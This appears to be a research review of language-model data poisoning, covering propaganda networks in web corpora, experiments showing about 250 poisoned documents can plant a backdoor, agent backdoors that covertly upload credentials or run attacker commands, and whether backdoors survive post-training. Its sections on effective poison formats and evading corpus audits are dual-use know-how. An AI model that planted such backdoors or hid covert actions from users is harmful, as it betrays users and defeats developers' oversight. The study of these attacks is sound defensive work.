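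*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, counted about 40,000 pages from the network's English site in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab expects that this will "almost certainly" skew future models, a stronger claim than its evidence supports. The open model it used for testing, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, was trained on data up to December 2023, before most of the pages existed, so DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from them.

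Evidence that chatbots repeat the network's claims is weaker than the headlines suggested. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported that in March 2025 the monitoring company NewsGuard found leading chatbots repeating the claims in 33% of responses. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. They ran 13 prompts repeatedly on four chatbots, and of the 416 responses, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the citations were in answers to very narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots were filling "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little.

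The low percentages that Alyukov and colleagues found are good evidence against a large effect in early 2025, at least in English. Their argument about data voids is less convincing, because a network that deliberately published on subjects nobody else covers would produce the same pattern, and they accept that someone can create a data void artificially. In any case, both studies tested chatbots that could search the web, and NewsGuard described the network as infiltrating "retrieved data", so neither study's percentages measure poisoning through training.

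### Propaganda that models have learned

DFRLab came closer to showing that a text had entered training data by testing an older article. It gave Llama 3.1 the first sentence of a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023. This is strong evidence that the article was in the training data. It is hardly evidence of poisoning, because RT had many human readers and could have written the article for them.

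The same test found nothing from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. Archived pages do not always end up in a model, as DFRLab concludes from this, but these pages may still have been in the training data, because models memorise only part of it. Glassbridge, a network of sites that spreads Chinese state media, faced the same obstacle as advertisers because its articles load through scripts. The archived copies that DFRLab checked had no article text. Paid press releases on its domains were ordinary text, and the model could reproduce some of them.

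The best evidence for an effect on a model's opinions concerns Chinese state news. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compared news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus. Over 3.1 million documents in that part of the corpus, or 1.64%, shared long passages with the state news, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%, depending on the term. Commercial models could also complete distinctive phrases from this news, at rates of 3% to almost 10%.

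The researchers then gave an open model, Llama 2 13B, extra pretraining on the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were almost 80% of the time more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a smaller effect, as did random Chinese web pages, so extra Chinese text alone does not explain the result. But the articles were concentrated at the end of pretraining, in a model previously trained on little Chinese, and the same number scattered through a large corpus might have less effect. Waight and colleagues call the experiment an imperfect approximation for related reasons.

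They also believe that the influence on commercial models has so far been unintentional. The state wrote for newspaper readers, and the models were trained on the newspapers. Unintentional influence is not data poisoning, but an attacker could use the same route. An auditor who opened the corpus would then find ordinary-looking news.

State media's share of filtered web text varies widely by language. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found 118 million state-media articles in the filtered FineWeb corpora, counting both government-controlled outlets and independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. These articles made up 0.19% of English pages in 2025 but 17.8% of all Uyghur pages, and more than half of the Uyghur articles came from controlled outlets. A judge that grades answers in a small language may therefore depend heavily on what one or two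 governments publish. The mix can also shift without anyone planting text. The controlled share of English state-media pages rose to 93% by mid-2025, and Li and colleagues attribute the last, steep part of that rise to independent publishers blocking crawlers.

### Blocking known sources

Some developers now filter out propaganda by excluding the sites that publish it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers excluded domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. They believed they were the first to filter training data for Russian state propaganda. A list of excluded domains is useful to an auditor because it rules out direct copies from those sites.

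Blocking known propaganda domains does not rule out the same text elsewhere. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched came from a known government or news domain. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia pages that cited Pravda sites as sources, so the network's claims can enter pages that no developer would block. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) tested a blocklist on 2,183 search results, in nine languages, that trained coders had read and labelled. The blocklist missed most of the documents that supported a Russian propaganda narrative, because many of them were on mainstream sites. Having a language model read each document worked better, but even the best model scored 0.73 on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The smaller models often mistook an article about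 a propaganda claim for one that endorsed it.

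## How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

The estimate of 6,300 comments assumed that an attacker needs 250 poisoned documents in the corpus. Until recently, researchers would have expected an attacker to need far more for a large model. They measured poison by its share of the training data, the *poison rate*, and assumed that the amount needed grows in proportion to the dataset. But if success depends on the *poison count*, the absolute number of poisoned documents, an attacker doesn't need more of them for a bigger dataset.

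*Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang et al., 2024) assumes an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pretraining data. Developers train larger models on more text, so the attacker has to supply more poisoned text to keep the same share. Under the common "Chinchilla-optimal" guideline of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 600 million parameters gets 12 billion tokens, of which the attacker has to supply 12 million. A model with 13 billion parameters gets 260 billion tokens, of which the attacker has to supply 260 million, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiments below. For a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, the figure is about 3.5 million documents.

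Zhang and colleagues' experiment could not show whether a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. They trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, and in a dataset of fixed size the number and the share always rise together. So there was little evidence that a backdoor needs a fixed share, which would make the largest models the safest because hardly anyone could plant that much text.

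### Seventy-two poisoned models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, the work by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute that produced the figure of 250. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data, and repeated every run with three random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in training), for a total of 72 models.

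The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that inserts flaws into code, for example, can usually be measured only after further training on that task.

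Their measure of success was perplexity, which is high when the tokens of a text are improbable. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ ln p(xₜ) )

where p(xₜ) is the probability that a language model assigns to token t, given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was noticeably worse by that point.

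With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250, it worked at every size, though the smallest model was, if anything, the hardest to poison. In Anthropic's chart of the 250-document runs, that model's perplexity ended training about 240 above its baseline, compared with roughly 400 to 520 for the other three. With 500 documents, all four finished between about 355 and 460 above baseline.

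The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the arithmetic for the 13-billion-parameter model is

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016% of the training data.

(The recipe above seems to produce shorter documents. The researchers probably drew the gibberish from one tokenizer's vocabulary and counted its tokens with another, which splits random strings into more pieces.) The same 420,000 tokens were 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's data. The attack still worked when the poison rate fell by a factor of about 22 from the smallest model to the largest.

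The researchers tried no counts between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, so 250 is not a measured minimum. In Anthropic's charts for the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models, perplexity starts to climb after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. For the 600-million-parameter model, the rise comes somewhere between 150 and 250, at about the same count whether the model was trained on half the standard amount of clean data, the standard amount or double.

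That last comparison is the cleanest evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters, because only the amount of clean data changes. But it covers only a fourfold range. Across the four model sizes, parameters and data grew together, and larger models tend to learn from fewer examples. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that extra clean data may dilute the poison a little while extra size makes the model quicker to learn it. An attacker who targets a large model needn't care whether this is happening. However, these runs do not cover a small judge built on a model that its developer trained for far longer than the guideline suggests.

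### A backdoor that switches languages

The researchers planted a second behaviour in Pythia 6.9B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to check that the result was not limited to gibberish. EleutherAI published saved copies from throughout Pythia's training, so the researchers could resume training from the halfway point and add poison there. This took much less compute than pretraining from scratch. In each poisoned example, they inserted a trigger of three Latin-sounding words at a random position and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation. They measured the *attack success rate*, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears, which here means the model switches from English to German.

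The experiments varied the poison rate by changing how many examples in a poisoned batch carried the trigger and how often a poisoned batch came up. (A batch is the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters.) Runs with different poison rates reached similar success rates after the same number of poisoned examples. Some details of these runs are unclear. The paper gives their length as 100 steps in one place and 300 in another, and the densities it lists, from 10% to 50% of a batch, imply higher poison rates than the 0.1% to 5% it reports. The comparison between runs probably still holds, but inferring a precise threshold from it would be unwise.

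The researchers also tested whether a model that has already trained on a lot of clean text is harder to poison. They took copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the 143,000 batches in the full run, and trained each copy on ten batches made up entirely of poisoned data. At the same learning rate (the setting for how far each adjustment moves the parameters), all three copies had a high attack success rate after four of these batches, with no visible difference between the copy with the least earlier training and the one with four times as much.

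The backdoored model also looked normal on ordinary tests, scoring within one percentage point of the clean model on each of eight standard benchmarks. Right after poisoning, strings that resembled the trigger sometimes made the model switch to German too, which could have exposed the backdoor. This side effect soon faded when training continued on clean text. Poison that arrives early in pretraining therefore leaves a more precise backdoor, which a tester who happens to try a similar phrase is less likely to notice.

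### Fine-tuning and clean data

The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a mixture of harmless instructions, harmful requests paired with refusals, and harmful requests containing a trigger paired with compliant answers. They varied the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, a much wider range than in pretraining. The backdoor's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and the models still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger.

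They repeated the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, with both the harmful-request backdoor and the switch to German. For the language switch, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to raise the attack success rate above 80% at every dataset size. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

The researchers also looked for equations that fit these results. With n for the size of the dataset and β for the poison count, they obtained

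Llama 3.1: success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

GPT-3.5 Turbo: success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

In both, the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grows extremely slowly, roughly as log log n. By these equations, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds about three poisoned examples for Llama and five for GPT-3.5. Other equations would fit nearly as well, as the researchers acknowledge, so the exact form means little, and extrapolating it to trillions of tokens would be a mistake. The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data. Lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples GPT-3.5 needed from 20 to 90.

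These results apply when poison is mixed in with clean data. Training on clean data afterwards can weaken a backdoor. When the researchers put all of Llama's poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and followed them with enough clean ones, the attack success rate fell almost to zero. In Pythia, the German backdoor weakened only slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been spread. The researchers compared only three such mixtures and did not draw a general rule from them.

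The researchers also trained the poisoned models directly against the planted behaviour. They treated German answers as a stand-in for harmful ones and trained the models to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples cut the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero on Pythia. This test favoured the defender because the extra training targeted the planted behaviour, which a developer could not do without knowing what to look for.

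### Why the count might matter more than the share

Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of gradient steps on poisoned data to learn a backdoor. A gradient step is one adjustment of the parameters, and each batch produces one. An attacker's 1,000 poisoned examples would influence 100 steps at ten per batch, but only two at 500 per batch. This would explain why the Pythia runs with more densely poisoned batches needed more poison to reach the same success rate. It also fits the learning-rate result, since a model taking smaller steps would need more of them.

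A few hundred documents scattered through a web-sized corpus almost never share a batch. If 250 of them were spread at random across Pythia's 143,000 batches, the expected number of pairs in the same batch would be about 0.2. The number of training steps that include a poisoned document would therefore be nearly equal to the number of poisoned documents, however much clean text surrounded them.

The hypothesis does not explain why the effect survives the clean training steps between poisoned documents. On average, the gaps between those documents were about 22 times longer in the 13-billion-parameter runs than in the standard 600-million-parameter ones. A plausible explanation is that clean text has little effect on what a model does after a string that clean text never contains. The slow decay in Pythia supports this. But because there was some decay, a model trained on a large enough corpus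 might lose most of what it had learned from one poisoned document before the next came along, and the number of poisoned documents needed would then rise. These experiments do not show whether that would happen, or at what corpus size. The researchers leave the gradient-step idea for further investigation.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyzes an exactly solvable toy model, a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes. An attacker adds a trigger to a fraction π of one class and relabels those inputs as the other. If the neuron's features stay fixed during training, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate scales as π^(−1/2). If the features adapt to the data, as they do in modern networks, it scales as π^(−1/4). Cutting π by a factor of 100 therefore requires a trigger 10 times as strong with fixed features, but only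 about 3.2 times as strong with adaptive ones. Networks trained on small image datasets showed a similar gap.

This helps to explain why low poison rates can be enough, but not why the number of poisoned documents needed would stay constant. In the toy model, a lower rate still puts the attacker at some disadvantage, and the formulas include only the rate, not the number of documents. The evidence for a constant number therefore comes from the experiments.

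### A replication in a tool-using agent

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested the claim on a more complicated behaviour. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to work as an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. When the date in its instructions falls in 2026, the backdoored agent does what the user asked but also runs a command that uploads the user's credentials, without mentioning the upload in its reply.

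The researchers made 161 fine-tuning runs with between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 benign ones. They counted a backdoor as installed if it appeared on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that threshold, even where those examples made up almost half of the data. Successful runs became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. This is good evidence that a high poison rate cannot make up for too few poisoned examples.

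The experiment is weaker evidence that a low poison rate does not hinder the attack. Because there were never more than 3,181 benign examples, any run with at least 750 poisoned ones had a poison rate of at least 19%. Pallakonda and colleagues report no steady trend when they group the runs by poison rate, but their figures show quite a strong one. The backdoor was installed in 2 of the 47 runs below 25% and in 21 of the 24 above 55%, and the only break in the trend is a dip in a middle group of 17 runs. Poison rate and the number of poisoned examples mostly rose together, so the data cannot separate their effects well. For this behaviour, the conclusion that a bigger clean corpus gives no protection rests on a fourfold range of benign data.

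The benign examples did, however, keep the backdoor hidden. Among the successful runs with at least as many benign examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 uploaded credentials on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. Only 7 of 27 did so when most of the examples were poisoned. An attacker who uses too much poison therefore gets a model that visibly misbehaves on ordinary requests. Someone who poisons a pretraining corpus from outside will hardly ever have that problem.

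Four training runs, each using 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples, differed only in their random seed. Their final training losses (the error that training tries to reduce) were within 0.007 of one another, yet their attack success rates were 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. An auditor with the complete dataset and the loss curve could not have told the weak backdoor from the strong ones. Finding the poisoned examples would still have been useful, but it would not have shown how the finished model behaves.

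In this scenario the attacker publishes the model and controls all of its training. The result supports the idea that a backdoor needs a minimum number of poisoned documents, but it doesn't show that anyone could get that many into the training data through the open web.

### What the number covers

The poison count needed varies a good deal from one experiment to another.

| Source | Training and model | Planted behaviour | Range of clean data | Poison needed |
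|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining, 600M to 13B parameters | Gibberish | 6 to 260 billion tokens | More than 100 documents, at most 250 |
| Souly and colleagues | Resumed pretraining, Pythia 6.9B | Switch to German | 35,000 to 142,000 earlier batches | About 4 fully poisoned batches |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Switch to German | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 examples |
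| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B | Hidden upload of credentials | 795 to 3,181 examples | At least 750 examples, often 1,000 or more |

Pythia's batches held 1,024 examples, so four batches contain about 4,100. The switch to German therefore took dozens of examples in one setting and thousands in another, although packing the poison into so few steps is probably about the least efficient way to deliver it. The count is "near-constant" in that it changes little when the same attack is run with more clean data, but other attacks may need more or fewer than 250 examples.

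More complex behaviours may need much more poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, roughly 240 times the 420,000 poisoned tokens above. Their largest agent then produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on about 92% of triggered prompts. The backdoor was far weaker at lower poison rates. The success of another attack, Phantom Transfer, depends on the poison rate rather than the number of poisoned documents. Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) combines many such experiments into one picture of an attack on AI agents, but explicitly does not assume that a success rate measured in one setting carries over to another. The figures in this section may not carry over to other settings either.

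The effect of document length is also unknown. The poisoned documents in the main experiment were all made to the same recipe, so the experiment cannot show whether the number of documents matters or the number of poisoned tokens. Anthropic remarks that an attacker who could be sure of getting one page into a corpus could make the page bigger, which assumes that the number of tokens matters rather than the number of documents. If so, 250 blog comments of about 50 tokens each would contain only 3% as many poisoned tokens as 250 of the experiment's documents.

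The researchers also put their poison straight into the training data. A real attacker has to get it past the curation pipeline first, and the rewriting test by Graf and colleagues showed that random gibberish is among the easier things to remove. Anthropic considers getting text into the training set a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents needed.

The largest model in these runs had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, about 1/23 the size of Olmo 3's corpus. The trend shows no sign of reversing at 13 billion parameters, so it probably continues somewhat beyond that size. But this is an extrapolation, and Anthropic says it is unclear how far the pattern holds.

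None of these experiments involved training a judge, so they don't show that 250 documents can corrupt one. A judge that answered a trigger with gibberish would return no usable verdict, and its developer would probably notice. An attacker would rather have it prefer the wrong one of two answers and write a fluent explanation. The number of poisoned documents needed to plant that behaviour is unknown. The nearest precedent that Souly and colleagues cite is by Wan and colleagues (2023), who made a language model treat chosen phrases as negative with as few as 100 poisoned examples, but they added these during instruction tuning, not pretraining. To affect a judge's verdicts, behaviour planted in pretraining would also have to survive the training that turns a text predictor into a judge. Souly and colleagues did not test realistic post-training, and they write that they "do not demonstrate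 any successful end-to-end poisoning attacks".

Even so, the result limits what an auditor can learn by reading a sample of a training corpus. If an attacker needed to poison 0.1% of the documents, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten poisoned ones, and the chance of drawing none would be less than 1 in 20,000. At 0.00016%, assuming poisoned documents are about as long as the rest, the same sample has only a 1.6% chance of containing any. An auditor would have to read about 430,000 documents to have an even chance of drawing a poisoned one, and would still have to recognise it. If the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays the same as corpora grow, the number an auditor must read grows in proportion to the corpus.

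## Whether planted behaviour survives later training

Poisoned documents that get past an auditor can affect a judge only if their influence survives post-training. Post-training may remove that influence, because it changes how a model answers people and uses examples that developers can choose far more carefully than they can check billions of web pages. But Souly and colleagues' German backdoor faded only slowly during further clean pretraining, and experiments with post-training have had mixed results.

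### Earlier findings

The best-known evidence that planted behaviour can survive later training is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), which found that clean safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews this work and adds that adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour) may only teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

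Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. Someone who can only post text on the web has no access to the fine-tuning stage.

Zhang and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data instead. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, then gave them clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The attacker controlled 0.1% of the pretraining tokens and used them for one of four attacks. Three planted backdoors, which made the model write gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth biased the model, without needing a trigger, towards certain products and false claims, such as that Mont Blanc is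 taller than Everest.

All of these persisted except compliance with harmful requests. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts and still had a clear effect when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. But Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it leaves any measurable difference from a clean model, so a persistent attack may leave only a slight bias.

After safety training, the models with the harmful-request backdoor were no less safe than clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models were too weak to learn the behaviour, since the models were trained on only about 5% of the usual amount of data. Another possible reason is that the harmful requests in the poison and the safety training came from the same public dataset, so the safety training taught the models to refuse requests very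 similar to those in the poison.

### A backdoor in a finished agent

Hu and colleagues planted a more complicated behaviour and put it through a longer training process. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and turned each model into an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. When the trigger is present, the agent is supposed to run a command that downloads and executes a program from the attacker's server.

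The rest of the training was clean. Supervised fine-tuning used about 150,000 examples, nearly half of them about command-line work. Preference training used 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers, and reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks with checkable results. This programme is small by commercial standards, but it includes all three stages that Olmo 3 went through.

The researchers tried two triggers. The *ordinary-string* trigger is a file path that includes a certain company's name, which an employee of that company might type anyway. The *rare-string* trigger is a sequence of unusual characters, so the attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The table gives the share of prompts on which the agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts, averaged over three training runs. The last column gives the success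 rate per attempt.

| Trigger | Parameters | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning (range of the three runs) | Single attempt, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6B | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% |
| Ordinary string | 1.7B | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% |
| Ordinary string | 4B | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% |
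| Rare string | 0.6B | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4B | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

Counting one success in 32 makes sense for an agent, because an attacker may need it to run the command only once. For a judge that gives one verdict per comparison, the last column is the better guide. The two measures also show how unevenly the rare-string backdoor worked. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

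1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 44%.

The actual figure was 10.5%, so a minority of prompts accounted for most of the successes.

The poisoned models otherwise behaved normally. After post-training, they never produced the command on a standard set of 300 command-line requests, and produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts on the rare-string test prompts with the trigger removed. Clean models never produced it. The poisoned models also matched the clean ones on tests of general ability.

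The difference between 92.7% for ordinary strings and 10.5% for the rare string reflects the type of request as well as the type of trigger, so the table does not show that ordinary strings make triggers nine times as effective. The ordinary-string prompts were requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is natural. For the rare string, the researchers excluded download and installation requests, so the agent had to add the attacker's command to an unrelated task. The controls also did not include setup requests with another company's path, so we can't tell from them how far the ordinary-string backdoor depended on the name.

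Testing a model before post-training could miss a backdoor of this kind. In one of the three 4B runs with the ordinary string, the pretrained model produced the command on only 1.3% of prompts. After fine-tuning, the first stage of clean post-training, all three runs reached at least 83.8%. Hu and colleagues say the 1.3% rate was low because the pretrained model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test.

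Preference training changed very little, perhaps because of how it works. Hu and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a prompt x with a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, DPO minimises

−log σ( β · [ log(π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)) ] )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability given by a frozen copy from before this stage, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely the model must stay to the copy. The model improves its score by favouring the preferred answer more strongly than the copy does. Here the copy had the backdoor too, and the pairs did not contain the trigger, so nothing in the formula worked directly against the backdoor.

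DPO can still remove a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning about 90 (2%) of the 4,500 examples that taught a model to refuse harmful requests created a backdoor that worked on over 90% of triggered prompts. Clean DPO then deactivated it, even though the frozen copy was again the poisoned model. Both experiments took their preference pairs from the same public dataset of safer and less safe answers. Those pairs deal with harmful requests, so they are directly relevant to a backdoor that stops a model refusing such requests, but have little to do with commands for setting up software. On this evidence, clean training may remove a backdoor when the clean examples concern the same kind of situation as the backdoor, even if none of them contains the trigger.

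### Stating a rule and demonstrating it

The success rates in the table come from poisoned documents that state a rule in ordinary prose, such as a changelog or forum answer mentioning that a certain path calls for a certain command. Hu and colleagues call such a document a *declaration*. They compared it with a *demonstration*, a made-up conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. The spice merchant could use either. A demonstration would be a transcript of a judge comparing two cakes and choosing the one made by the blue teapot method. A declaration would be an article about baking contests mentioning that judges always give first prize to cakes made by that method.

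Declarations worked far better than demonstrations. With demonstrations, the 4B agent's final success rate in 32 attempts was 3.2% for the ordinary string and 0.0% for the rare one. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a pattern of response, which later conversations can overwrite, while a declaration teaches something more like a belief, which the model can apply in formats that never appeared in the poisoned data. Clean training teaches the model how to use its tools but never contradicts the belief.

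Research on implanting false facts is consistent with this explanation. *Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned models on invented documents and found that stating the false fact directly and keeping the documents consistent with one another helped. Making the documents look realistic and attributing the claims to credible people and institutions mattered much less.

The comparison between the two methods was not quite even, since the declarations came in 50 styles and the demonstrations in 20. The demonstrations also used 32 conversation formats, none of them the agent's own, because an outside attacker would not know which format the developer will choose. Demonstrations can work under those conditions, as they did for Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, but producing gibberish is probably much easier to learn than inserting an exact command into a reply.

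### The amount of poison

Hu and colleagues count 50,000 documents as 0.01% of this corpus, so 0.1% is about 500,000 documents. At the odds Graf and colleagues estimated for blog comments, an attacker would have to post about 12.6 million comments to get that many into a corpus. The poisoned documents also averaged about 200 tokens, several times the length of a typical planted comment.

Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts of poisoned data with the 4B model and the rare string, in a single run each. In the run with the full 0.1%, the trigger succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on 20.0% of prompts. That figure fell to 0.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents and was 1.4% with 2,500. The 1.4% is 14 of 1,000 prompts, with about one success in every 1,400 attempts overall. The effect is probably real, because the same prompts without the trigger produced no successes, but a judge that gave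 the wrong verdict so rarely would be of little use to an attacker.

Success rates varied so much between runs that it is hard to say how much poisoned data the backdoor needs. One 1.7B model trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents reached a 20.8% success rate with the rare string. That is more than twice the best result from the three 1.7B models trained on a larger corpus with about ten times as many poisoned documents. The difference could be due to the smaller corpus or to chance.

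None of the five runs with 250 documents produced any successes after post-training. This is compatible with the original figure of 250, because Anthropic describes the backdoors behind that figure as simple, with low-stakes behaviour. For the ordinary string, which gave the strongest results, the researchers tested the 4B model with 250 documents and about 500,000, but nothing in between. The number of documents needed could lie almost anywhere in that range.

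### A preference that mostly disappeared

Graf and colleagues also trained models on poisoned text, and fine-tuning removed most of the effect. They planted a preference for one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, with no trigger. Their five models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and each trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. The poison was short questions and answers like those in a comment section. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples, without preference training or reinforcement learning.

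The test compared two versions of the same answer with the brand names swapped. The score was the share of cases in which the model gave a higher probability to the version that favoured the attacker's brand. At a poison rate of 0.1%, poisoning raised the score of the smallest pretrained model by 18.6 percentage points over a clean model of the same size, and 7.4 points remained after fine-tuning. In the largest model, the increase fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. Fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in the smallest model and about 14% in the largest.

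The remaining effect in the larger models may be partly noise. With 20 held-out items for each of three pairs of brands, a shift of two or three points is too small to mean much. In the largest model, the shift was also nearly the same at a poisoning rate of 0.001% (2.3 points) as at a rate a hundred times higher.

Most of these results come from poison with "User" and "Assistant" labels, which a filter could easily detect. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels, so that the text looked more like ordinary comments, the models learned the preference just as well in pretraining. But after fine-tuning, the shift was 0.1 points in the 709-million-parameter model and −0.3 in the largest. A merchant who relied on short comments praising cinnamon might therefore get them into a corpus without affecting the finished judge.

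### Whether the results conflict

Hu and colleagues found that a backdoor survived better in larger models, while Graf and colleagues found that a preference survived less well in them. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of test as Graf and colleagues to study biased beliefs, but found that the bias persisted.

| | Hu and colleagues | Graf and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
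| Planted behaviour | Running a command after a trigger | Preferring a brand, no trigger | Preferring a product or false fact, no trigger |
| Measure | Command appears in the output | Which of two answers is more probable | Which of two answers is more probable |
| Parameters | 0.6B to 4B | 65M to 1.3B | 604M to 7B |
| Pretraining tokens | 100 billion at every size | 2.6 to 52 billion, rising with size | 100 billion at every size |
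| Clean post-training | Fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, preference training |
| Outcome | Survived, more in larger models | Mostly gone, more so in larger models | Survived |

The different measures do not explain the different outcomes. Comparing probabilities is the more sensitive test, because it can reveal a bias too small to change what the model writes, yet it detected less. Allowing 32 attempts raises Hu and colleagues' figures, but the 4B model still succeeded in half of single attempts with the ordinary string.

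The way the data grew with model size does not seem to explain it either. Graf and colleagues kept the poison rate constant, so their largest model was trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens as their smallest, yet it kept less of the preference. Hu and colleagues used the same corpus for every size in their main runs, but also tried corpora that grew with the model. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the larger model again ended higher, at 20.8% for the 1.7B model and 0.6% for the 0.6B, though this is only one run of each.

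The models in Hu and colleagues' experiment went through the most stages of post-training but did not lose the most planted behaviour. The two experiments with DPO suggest that what the training examples are about may matter more than the number of stages. Outcomes varied similarly in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, where fine-tuning removed some of the agents' existing backdoors, weakened others and left the rest in place.

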